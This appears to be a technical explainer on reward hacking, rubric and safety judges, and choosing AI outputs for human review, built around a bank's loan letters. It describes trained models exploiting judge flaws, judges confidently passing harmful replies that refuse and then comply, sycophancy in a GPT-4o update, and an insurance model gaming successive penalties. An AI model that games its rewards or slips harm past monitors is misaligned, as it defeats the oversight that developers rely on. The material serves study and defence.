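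The proof assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to label without knowing anything about their quality, so it does not cover a bank that collects new labels during training on the letters its AI model has started to write. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), collecting new labels helps, but each round of retraining on fresh human feedback brings a smaller gain than the last.

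In both sets of experiments, a reward model took the place of human judgement. The formulas describe the general pattern, but the bank can't use them to predict when its own letters will start to get worse, so someone has to read the letters.

### How a policy exploits a rubric judge

A policy can also exploit an AI judge that marks answers against a rubric. Developers rarely know what flaws their judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted some. In their training environment, CHERRL, the reward for an answer is

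**reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b**

where b is 1 if the answer has a particular feature and 0 if it does not. The rubric score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an AI judge without the planted flaw. The four features were certain words, kind closing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout.

The researchers trained a small language model in eight runs, on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, with one feature at a time. In six runs, the model learned to exploit the flaw, and the reward climbed while the rubric score stalled or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478. In the other two runs, the model never found the flaw, probably because the feature was rare in answers of that kind.

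The model began exploiting a flaw sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature that the reward model overrated. In health answers, kind closing phrases were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model began exploiting it at step 460. For the bank, a reward model that overrates courteous closings could be exploited sooner than one that overrates an odd phrase.

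The damage may not show up on a general benchmark. After training on instructions with the self-praise flaw, the model scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, down from 31.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, barely changed, going from 10.3 to 10.5.

Two of the authors checked the rubric score by marking answers from 24 randomly chosen training steps, using the same rubrics as the judge. Their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This error doesn't affect the gap between the reward and the rubric score, which comes entirely from the planted bonus, but it does affect the claim that quality stalled or fell. The judge could be accurate on ordinary answers but score exploitative ones too high, and an average over all the sampled steps might not show this.

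Five authors also checked whether people could see the exploitation. They labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the point where it began, without knowing the training step or the reward. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the rest. However, they knew which feature to look for, so the check tested whether they could recognise a known trick, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

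Wang and colleagues suggest comparing answers from across training to find when a habit developed. An auditor reads early and late answers, picks out a habit that has grown, counts how often it appears at several points in between, and then reads closely around the point where it starts to increase sharply. An auditor who reads only the final answers may notice the habit but can't tell which earlier version of the model is free of it.

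Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied flaws that AI judges already had. They trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

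The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a criterion. If the bank's rubric required a letter to state the reason for refusal and explain how to appeal, such a judge might pass a letter that stated only the reason. The judges also credited points that an answer only implied, and accepted related ideas in place of the right ones.

A better judge can't make up for a poor rubric. On the medical questions, when the panel of three models applied the rubric, it preferred the answers of the policy trained with the strong judge for 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original policy's answers for 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised false or irrelevant material.

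Medical and science experts had checked the panel on about 3,200 pass-or-fail decisions in each field. Each panel member scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored only 4 to 6 points lower than the strong one, yet it wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria during training. A small difference between judges on a fixed test can therefore grow large when a policy trains against them. The experts labelled answers from older models under different rubrics, so their check does not show how well the panel grades answers from a model trained to score well with a judge.

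A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is still useful. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that policies tended to exploit more accurate judges less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy. With so few pairings, the true correlation could be much weaker.

People also agree with AI judges less on some criteria than on others. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 600 decisions by GPT-4o and found 91% agreement after weighting the criteria. Most disagreements were about qualities such as completeness and clarity, and few were about facts or explicit constraints.

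In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family score the same answers every 20 training steps. A growing difference between their scores suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge, while a constant difference means only that one judge is stricter. This check fails if the judges share a flaw, because exploiting it raises both scores.

### A four-stage protocol for safety judges

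*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check an automatic safety judge before and during training, with shared flaws as its main concern. The method was tested mainly on Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability. Jev reads a prompt and a response and gives the probability p that the response is harmful. The reward is 1 − p, so safer-looking responses get higher rewards.

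Jev estimates the probability p that a response is harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 2%, Jev passes the response with 98% confidence. If p is 40%, its confidence is only 60%. A developer can set a confidence threshold and send every verdict below it to a stronger AI judge. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes at or above the threshold, so it doesn't go to the stronger judge.

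The protocol has four stages.

1. Before training, the developer fixes the wording of the question and the threshold. The threshold is the lowest one at which at least 95% of the judge's confident verdicts are right, measured on 100 responses that people have labelled. For Jev this gave 0.93.
2. The developer compares the judge with human labels on a larger set of existing responses and counts the errors in each direction.
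3. During training, two other AI judges score the policy's responses. They have no influence on the reward. The developer uses their verdicts to track how much harm the training judge passes with confidence.
4. People label 200 responses from the last 50 training steps.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and made no confident false alarms. Every confident error therefore let a harmful response through, which is the kind of error a policy can exploit.

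Other judges made many of the same mistakes. Of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, confidently missed 15 and 16, respectively. If the judges' errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of the 30. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but increased the share of all responses that had to go to the stronger judge from 19% to 63%.

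#### The share and the amount of passed harm

The third stage uses two measures. The share is the number of confident misses divided by the number of harmful responses. The amount is the number of confident misses divided by all responses to harmful prompts. (Lee and colleagues call them the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate.)

Suppose the bank uses a similar judge to detect misleading letters, and looks at 1,000 letters early in training and 1,000 late. The table gives invented figures for two ways the training might go.

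| | Misleading letters | Passed with confidence | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1.0% |
| Late, if passed harm shrinks | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Late, if passed harm grows | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

The share rises in both cases. In the middle row, training has reduced both the misleading letters that the judge detects and those it misses, but the detected ones have fallen faster. Fewer applicants therefore receive a misleading letter that the judge has passed. Lee and colleagues call this concentration. In the bottom row, the policy has learned to mislead in ways the judge doesn't detect, which they call escape. The total number of misleading letters has fallen here too, so a developer who tracked only the total would see an improvement.

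A training run passes the third stage if the 95% confidence interval for the change in the amount lies wholly below zero. An interval wholly above zero means escape, and the developer should change the judge or the form of the reward. The run goes to the human audit if the interval includes zero, or if the amount has risen significantly according to the second reference judge.

According to Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. Seven runs passed, and four needed the audit. In one typical run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of responses to harmful prompts. The amount fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, while the share rose from 14% to 18%.

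The researchers also turned the same judge's probability into a yes-or-no reward, giving 1 to any response with p below 0.5 and 0 to the rest. In both of these runs, by contrast, the amount rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Yet both policies ended up safer than the original on HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have accepted them. The policy also learns less from a yes-or-no reward, because it learns by comparing eight responses to the same prompt, and in 92% of such groups for harmful prompts all eight earned the same reward.

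The result also depends on the reference judge. When WildGuard supplied the reward, the amount barely changed according to Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b, the other reference judge. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. No person checked these runs, so it is unclear which reference judge was more accurate.

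#### What the human audit found

For the last stage, two people labelled 200 responses from two of the four runs that had not clearly passed. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, eight (13.3%) received a final human label of "harmful". Qwen3Guard had therefore overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold, depending on which of its flags are counted. The downward trend would still hold if the overstatement stayed constant during training, but the audit sampled only the last 50 steps, so it can't show whether that was the case.

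The audit found ten confident misses. GPT-4o mini, the stronger judge that was supposed to handle doubtful cases, caught none of them when the researchers showed it the same responses. Two much newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and no others. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, but they suggest that adding another AI judge does little to catch this kind of error.

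The human labels were also unreliable. Cohen's κ between the two annotators was 0.21, whereas the five authors looking for known tricks in CHERRL had averaged 0.87 on a weighted version of the same statistic. When the two annotators disagreed, the final label followed one annotator chosen for that role. A third of the 60 responses would have counted as harmful if a "harmful" label from either annotator had been enough, and none would have if both had been required to agree. The protocol sets no level at which a run fails the audit, and with this much disagreement, the rule for settling disputes could decide the result.

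#### Re-checking after the judge changes

When the vendor of a commercial judge releases a new version, Lee and colleagues repeat the comparison with human labels, check whether the old threshold still meets the 95% rule, and measure the share and amount again in training runs that use the new version. They keep the old threshold as long as it meets the rule. A completely different judge has to go through all four stages.

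Jev was updated during the study, and rescoring all 4,324 existing responses with the new version cost 14 US cents. The new version had 29 confident misses and still no confident false alarms, and it agreed with the old one on at least 98% of the responses in every dataset. At the old threshold, 97% of its confident verdicts were right. Choosing a new threshold from scratch would have lowered it from 0.93 to 0.86 because of one or two of the 100 calibration examples, so more responses would have passed without a second check.

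This is only one small update. Lee and colleagues set only the threshold rule in advance and based the other criteria on what they saw in the study. Other developers still need to test the protocol on judges and policies that were not used to design it.

### How many outputs to audit

An audit that finds nothing wrong does not show that nothing is wrong. If a fraction p of outputs are harmful, a random sample of n outputs contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves reasonably possible:

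**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n**

If the bank audits 200 random letters and finds none that mislead, the limit is about 1.5%, so there could still be about 1,500 misleading letters in every 100,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need to audit about 3,000 letters and find none that mislead.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they catch only 50%, finding none in a sample of 200 is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%. An audit of a reward model therefore depends on the reviewers' catch rate as much as a check on a single letter does.

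Sampling more heavily where problems are likely makes better use of reviewers' time. Lee and colleagues took 60 of their 200 responses from the small group on which Jev and Qwen3Guard disagreed, and found eight of the ten confident misses among them. The other two were among 98 responses that both judges had called safe. Refusals make up almost 95% of that group, and after adjusting for this, the researchers estimated its rate of harm at 0.1%. An auditor still can't skip the outputs that every judge approves, because a group with a 0.1% rate of harm can contain nearly as many harmful responses as a group a hundredth of its size with a 13% rate.

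The timing of an audit matters as much as its size. In CHERRL, the model began to exploit the self-praise flaw at steps 460 and 478, so an audit at step 400 could have found nothing, and serious exploitation could still have followed. Auditing 200 letters at each of ten points in training takes 2,000 labels. A bank that can't label that many could audit fewer letters at each point and look for habits that are growing, but it would have weaker evidence about rare harm.

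### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

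OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

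Before a launch, OpenAI's own experts spend time talking to the new model. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while.

The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

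The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. The expert testers judged the model by a different standard, which is probably why they noticed something that did not appear in the test results.

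OpenAI monitored the release over the following two days. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the process took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its launch process so that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

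It is hard to judge from this one case how much weight such impressions deserve. OpenAI did not publish how many testers doubted the update, or how often testers had doubted earlier updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers doubt most new models, a rule that lets their doubts block a launch will also stop many good ones. The company has not said how strong or widely shared the doubts must be to block a launch.

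## Enforcing the rules of a field with rubrics, automatic checks and expert sign-off

Some requirements on an AI system are fixed rules that its output must follow, however good it is otherwise. A bank's refusal letter has to give the reason, an insulin dose has to stay below a limit, and a purchasing assistant has to keep to its budget. Developers can lower the reward during training for outputs that break such rules, software can block those outputs, or the organisation can require an expert's signature before an output takes effect.

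| Method | Who writes the rule | Who validates it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Developers, or experts who write a rubric | Developers, by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones | High quality outweighs the penalty, or the judge misses the breach |
| Automatic block | Experts state the rule and programmers code it | Programmers, with test cases that should pass or fail | The output meets the coded rule but defeats its purpose |
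| Expert sign-off | A profession, a regulator or the organisation | Other experts, by judging the same cases independently | The expert misses the breach, signs without checking or reads the rule differently from a colleague |

### Penalties and gates

A simple reward with a penalty is

**r = quality − λ × violations**

where λ is the cost of each broken rule. Suppose a warm, clear letter that leaves out the reason for refusal has a quality of 0.9, and a stiff letter that includes it has a quality of 0.6. The first letter earns 0.9 − λ, so it still beats the compliant one unless λ exceeds 0.3. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a λ above 1 ensures that no breach pays, provided the judge detects it.

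A judge that detects only 60% of breaches lowers the average penalty to 0.6λ, so λ has to exceed 0.5. If the judge also wrongly flags 10% of compliant letters, λ has to exceed 0.6.

A gate gives zero reward to any answer with a violation, so developers don't have to choose λ. The letter without a reason earns 0 and the stiff one earns 0.6. Even if the judge detects only 60% of violations, the letter without a reason earns 0.36 on average, which is still less than the stiff one. It earns more only if the judge detects fewer than a third of violations.

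The gate's drawback is that a letter with one violation gets the same reward as a letter with five. As with the yes-or-no safety reward, the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward. If only 5% of the policy's letters comply, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no compliant letter. In those groups, a penalty would still favour the letter with the fewest violations. A gate also needs a quality scale that starts at zero. Ordinary reward model scores can be negative, and if a compliant letter scored −2, a letter that broke the rule would get a higher reward because the gate would set its score to zero.

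Penalties and gates apply only during training, and the trained model may still break the rule on an unusual request. A block catches some of these cases, but it will catch few if it uses the same judge as training, because the model has already learned to avoid the breaches that judge detects. Someone also has to decide whether, after a block, the model tries again, the bank sends a standard letter, or a person takes over.

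### Rubrics written by physicians

The best-known expert-written rubrics are in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of these physicians. In each case, usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a single criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since physicians passed 77% of answers, two who each passed that share at random would agree about 65% of the time, which puts Cohen's κ slightly below 0.4. HealthBench's own analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, about the same as between physicians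 and the AI grader, GPT-4.1. Matching physicians as well as they match one another is therefore a low standard for a grader that enforces a safety rule.

Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would barely reduce disagreement, because the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and chance. Filling in missing information may help more. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain, but missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds.

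About 70% of the criteria also call for a value judgement, according to a majority vote of three AI models. Physicians disagreed in 26% of cases about emergency referrals, where a clear rule would matter a great deal.

*InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models, left out HealthBench because by November 2026 the benchmark no longer separated leading models well enough. The comparison used HealthBench Professional instead, which has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Among the ten models that ranked highest overall, the median score was 69.1 out of 100 for communication with patients and 47.0 for medical calculation, the skill closest to keeping a dose limit. For safety and ethics, the median was 48.8, and scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. The rubrics give partial credit, so a score of 47 doesn't mean that 53% of answers were wrong.

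Partial credit, like a small penalty, lets an answer make up for breaking a rule by doing well elsewhere. HealthBench Professional awards up to 10 points for meeting a criterion and deducts up to 10 for unsafe behaviour, so an answer could lose points for a dangerous dose and regain them with a thorough explanation.

Some medical tests give no credit for work that falls below a minimum standard. *ClinConsensus* gives none to an answer that covers too few of a case's 30 criteria. Physicians calibrated the threshold, but an answer could still pass without meeting the most important criterion. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents in a health-record system, counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. Cases have 6.7 checkpoints on average. In *InclusionMed*'s results, the ten leading models passed about 86% of checkpoints. If failures were independent, only about 38%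 of cases would have none.

CHI-Bench applies a similar standard to US healthcare administration, including requests for an insurer's approval before treatment. An agent must follow an operations handbook and pass both software checks and a rubric. The best two models succeeded in about 25% of runs. OpenAI's two leading models succeeded in 16% and 14%, although they took the top two places in all six named medical specialties on HealthBench Professional. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company uses both versions of HealthBench to measure its progress, so its models may be unusually well suited to these rubrics. The two tests also cover different work, which could explain the gap equally well.

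### An insurance model that needed four rounds of penalties

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe INS-S1, a family of insurance models from the Chinese company Ant Group, in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*. One of their rules was that an answer should contain only what its source documents support. A separate model called HHEM checked this, and the reward was based on its results. The developers then added penalties as they saw the model being trained exploit each version of the reward.

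1. With only the reward from HHEM, the model copied text from the prompt word for word.
2. The developers penalised copying, and the model mixed Chinese with English so that its text no longer matched the source.
3. They required consistent language, and the model fell into repetitive sentence patterns.
4. They penalised repetition and reported no further exploit.

Copied text is always supported by its source, so copying satisfied the rule as written. Each new penalty depended on a person noticing a behavior that the existing checks allowed.

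The rate of unsupported content fell from 2.8% to 0.6% after training, with little change in general ability. However, HHEM was used for both the reward and the final measurement, the same weakness that OpenAI's A/B test had in the GPT-4o case. In a more informative blind comparison on real business questions, the largest INS-S1 model had a factuality rate of 92.5%, compared with 89.6% for a general model given the same business training. These figures measure something different from HHEM, but they suggest that customers would meet errors far more often than 0.6% of the time.

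Zhu, Guo and colleagues used a gate for another goal, which was to keep the model's reasoning short:

**reward = accuracy × (α + β × brevity)**

A wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, a correct answer gets 0.8 if it is long and up to 1 if it is short. If the developers had added a separate reward for brevity, the model could have received it for short wrong answers.

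### A corporate model that passed its checks with empty answers

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Russian company T-Tech trained one model to serve more than 200 internal applications. In a sample of 2,500 responses, 37.9% of failures involved formatting or other instructions, many of which software can check.

The team started with 54 handwritten rules and had a language model expand them to 72,000. For each rule, it wrote eight checking programs and three test cases per program. The team discarded programs that gave the wrong verdict on too many test cases. They then had a model describe each remaining program as an instruction and discarded programs whose description differed too much from the original rule, which left about 43,000 rules.

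When the team used these programs as the reward, the average reward rose while the answers became much shorter. In one example, the user asked how many people in a sample of 250 would be expected to have allergies if one in five Americans has them, and required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model printed the seven letters on separate lines without giving the answer, 50. More testing of the acrostic checker would not have revealed a fault, because the checker correctly applied its rule, which did not require the model to answer the question.

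The team corrected the reward by adding a separate judgement of quality:

- V + 1 if the answer passes the check and its quality score is above a threshold
- V − 0.5 if it passes but its quality score is at or below the threshold
- V if it fails the check

V is the reward from the checking programs. A reward model scores each answer's quality, and the threshold is the average score of eight answers to the same prompt from a larger model. If V is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a good answer in acrostic form earns 2, the seven bare letters earn 0.5, and a helpful answer without the acrostic earns 0. The rule still takes priority, but the model earns the most by both following it and answering the question.

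With this reward, the full-size model's compliance on a Russian instruction-following test rose from 78.7% to 82.7%. Its score on a general Russian benchmark also rose, which would be unlikely if it were still giving empty answers. But its score on the company's own requests fell slightly, from 66.0 to 64.3.

The reward for using software tools had a similar gap. It gave credit only for an exact match with the expected action, and the model learned to call a tool whenever it was in doubt. The team added training examples in which no tool was suitable. Tsymboi and colleagues still recommend checking every tool call before it runs. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report on two models that process images and text, warns that a slight weakness in one skill's reward can make the whole training run collapse.

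### A social-science pipeline with human gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested expert sign-off on HLER, a system in which AI agents carry out a social-science study from the research question to a draft paper. They ran it 200 times in the main experiment and 80 times in a follow-up. The main experiment used four datasets, including modern health surveys and population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

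Both arms used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for shared reasoning tasks. In the ungated arm, the model wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the gated arm, fixed programs did the data work, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. The person approved the question before seeing any results and the method before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive finding could not influence those choices.

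Three expert reviewers judged each run on three criteria without being told which arm it came from. The majority decided, and the average κ between pairs of reviewers was 0.67.

| Share of runs | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17% | 63% |
| Causal method not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Results or text inconsistent | 22% | 71% |
| Counted as a failure overall | 16% | 72% |

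In the gated arm, the overall failure rate is lower than the rate for each separate fault because the researchers counted the person's refusal to publish a flawed study as a success in containing the failure. In at least 19 gated runs, reviewers found the causal method not credible, but the runs did not count as failures, presumably because the person had refused to publish the studies.

That way of counting makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers from readers, but then the failure rate should cover only the papers that got through. With at least 19 refusals, at most 81 papers got through, and at least 20% of those had a critical defect. If the aim is to produce sound research, the better comparison is 35% of runs without a credible causal method against 69%, so the gated design roughly halved the problem. The researchers don't report how many sound studies the person turned down, so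 the false alarm rate is unknown. Reviewers could also have told which arm a record came from if it ended in a refusal.

The follow-up separated the human gates from the fixed programs, with 20 runs in each condition.

| Failure rate | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Fixed programs lowered the failure rate by 25 to 35 percentage points, and human gates lowered it by 15 to 25. Where fixed programs were already in place, adding the gates reduced failures from seven runs to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhu, Wang and Zhang see tentative signs that the two measures strengthen each other. The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which fixed programs halve the failure rate and gates cut it by about a third. Together they would leave a failure rate of about 23%, close to the 20%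 observed.

### Which rules code can check

In one of the gated runs, code tested an assumption behind a study, and a person judged whether the study was still worth publishing. The system was studying whether a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, and compared rural residents with urban ones. The comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a fixed program found that they were not. The AI agents played this down in early drafts and suggested repairs. Later reviews treated it as a serious defect, and the person refused publication.

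Code can enforce a rule on its own if the necessary facts are available as data and passing the check means meeting the rule's purpose. A spending cap usually meets both conditions, as does a requirement to state the deadline for an appeal, but many rules do not. When Tsymboi and colleagues tried to extract checkable rules from real requests at T-Tech, only about a third of the requests yielded programs that passed their quality tests.

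They also measured how far objective criteria could replace judgement. Three annotators marked each answer in a pair against a list of criteria and separately chose the better answer. Objective criteria came from the fixed part of a request, and subjective ones depended on the particular text. For summaries, the objective criteria alone predicted the annotators' choice with a κ of 0.72, and adding the subjective ones raised this to 0.85. For newly written content, adding them raised κ from 0.49 to 0.87. When the two were combined, an answer that failed any objective criterion lost outright, and the subjective criteria decided between answers that had passed.

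The bank could check its letters in the same order. Software can block a letter that gives no reason, omits the appeal deadline or quotes an income that doesn't match the applicant's file. A loan officer then has to judge whether the stated reason is the real one and whether the applicant will understand it. Some limits need exceptions. If a doctor may have good reason to exceed the usual dose, the software should hold the dose until the doctor signs for it, but block any dose above a second, higher limit even if the doctor signs.

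## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

A fixed rule can pick out some outputs for review, such as any drug dose above the usual limit. Most of a bank's loan refusal letters trigger no such rule, and the bank has too few loan officers to read them all carefully, so it has to choose which ones they read.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the AI's draft is right, q the chance that the result is right after a review, C the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Without a review, errors cost the bank (1 − p)C on average. With one, they cost (1 − q)C, and the bank also pays c for the officer's time. The review is therefore worthwhile when

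**(q − p)·C > c**

Suppose an error costs $500 and a review costs $20. A review then pays for itself only if it raises the chance of a right result by more than 20/500, or 0.04. If q is 0.95, the bank should send the officer every draft with p below 0.91. For a draft with p = 0.80, a review prevents $75 of expected losses. For one with p = 0.93, it prevents only $10, so the bank saves money by sending the letter without review. A less reliable reviewer improves the result less, so if q is only 0.90, the threshold falls to 0.86.

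This calculation treats q as fixed, as if the officer judged each application from scratch. In practice, the officer sees the AI's draft and may accept it without checking. Suppose the officer accepts half of the drafts unchecked and gets 95% of the others right. For a draft with p = 0.85, q is then halfway between 0.85 and 0.95, or 0.90. If the officer accepted every draft, q would equal p, and no review would be worth its cost, however expensive the error.

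Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs of deference to AI among 416 people who answered safety-related questions. Working without AI help, groups of three raters were right on 36.7% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong. Groups that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because raters who saw Sonnet's answers did better on the questions it got right. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the difference.

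An average q over all drafts can therefore mislead the bank. The bank sends the officer the drafts the AI is most likely to have got wrong, so it needs to know how often the result is right after review on those drafts.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

C.-K. Chow studied the same choice in papers on automatic recognition in 1957 and 1970. His machine could classify an item, such as a printed character, or decline to. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of c, the machine should decline when its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the bank's rule for a reviewer who is always right. If a review costs 4% as much as an error, Chow's threshold would be 0.96, compared with 0.91 for the officer who is right 95% of the time.

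The machine only has to determine which side of the threshold an answer's probability falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work in which his rule performed poorly when the probability estimates were far off.

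Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced under that name in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), allows for people being better at some cases than at others. The system learns from past cases for which it has both a person's answer and the right one, then passes on the cases where the person is likely to do better than it would. In the bank's terms, it estimates q as well as p for each draft. An officer may understand parental leave much better than the AI but be only about as good at adding up debts. If p is 0.85 for a draft on each subject, the bank should send the officer the one about parental leave, where q is 0.97, rather than the one about debts, where q is 0.86.

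The bank would need officers' judgements on many past cases to estimate q this way, and would have to collect new ones if a change to the software affected how officers work. The gains are also uncertain. The 260 routing set-ups that Shi and colleagues tested did slightly worse on average than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better.

### Why calibration is not enough

The bank has to estimate p, often from the model's own stated confidence. These estimates are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the drafts with an estimate of 0.90 are right. They also have to discriminate, which means they are higher for right drafts than for wrong ones. If the model gets 95% of drafts right and gives every draft a p of 0.95, its estimates are perfectly calibrated, but the bank can't use them to choose which drafts to send to the officer.

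A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Perfect discrimination gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Shi and colleagues found values of 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Developers can improve calibration by rescaling the scores, for example by turning every 95% into 80%, but this doesn't improve discrimination because the answers stay in the same order.

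Two equally accurate models can therefore need very different amounts of review. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence, and the least confident verdicts went to review. The reliability of the whole system is

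**accepted share × accuracy of accepted verdicts + reviewed share × reviewers' success rate**

GPT-5.4 alone was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases, but Sonnet 5 in only 29.6%. However, no clinician reviewed these verdicts, and the analysis assumed a success rate for reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which the system still meets its target. A hospital could compare that rate with its own reviewers' performance.

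Calibration still matters if the bank uses a fixed threshold such as 0.91. A threshold that works for one task may fail on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested Jev, the commercial judge, in a system that passes doubtful items to a stronger AI judge. On RewardBench 2, a threshold chosen on other data sent no items to the stronger judge. The paper concludes that developers need a few hundred labelled items from the new task to set the threshold. A bank that has tuned its threshold on mortgages should retest it before using it for car loans.

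### Confidence, stakes, disagreement and random samples

| Which outputs a person reads | Errors this tends to find | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Those with low confidence | Errors on cases where the AI is unsure | Confident misses |
| Those with high stakes | Errors that would cost the most | Errors in routine cases, which may add up |
| Those on which two models disagree | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
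| A random sample | Some of every common kind | Most errors, because the sample is small |

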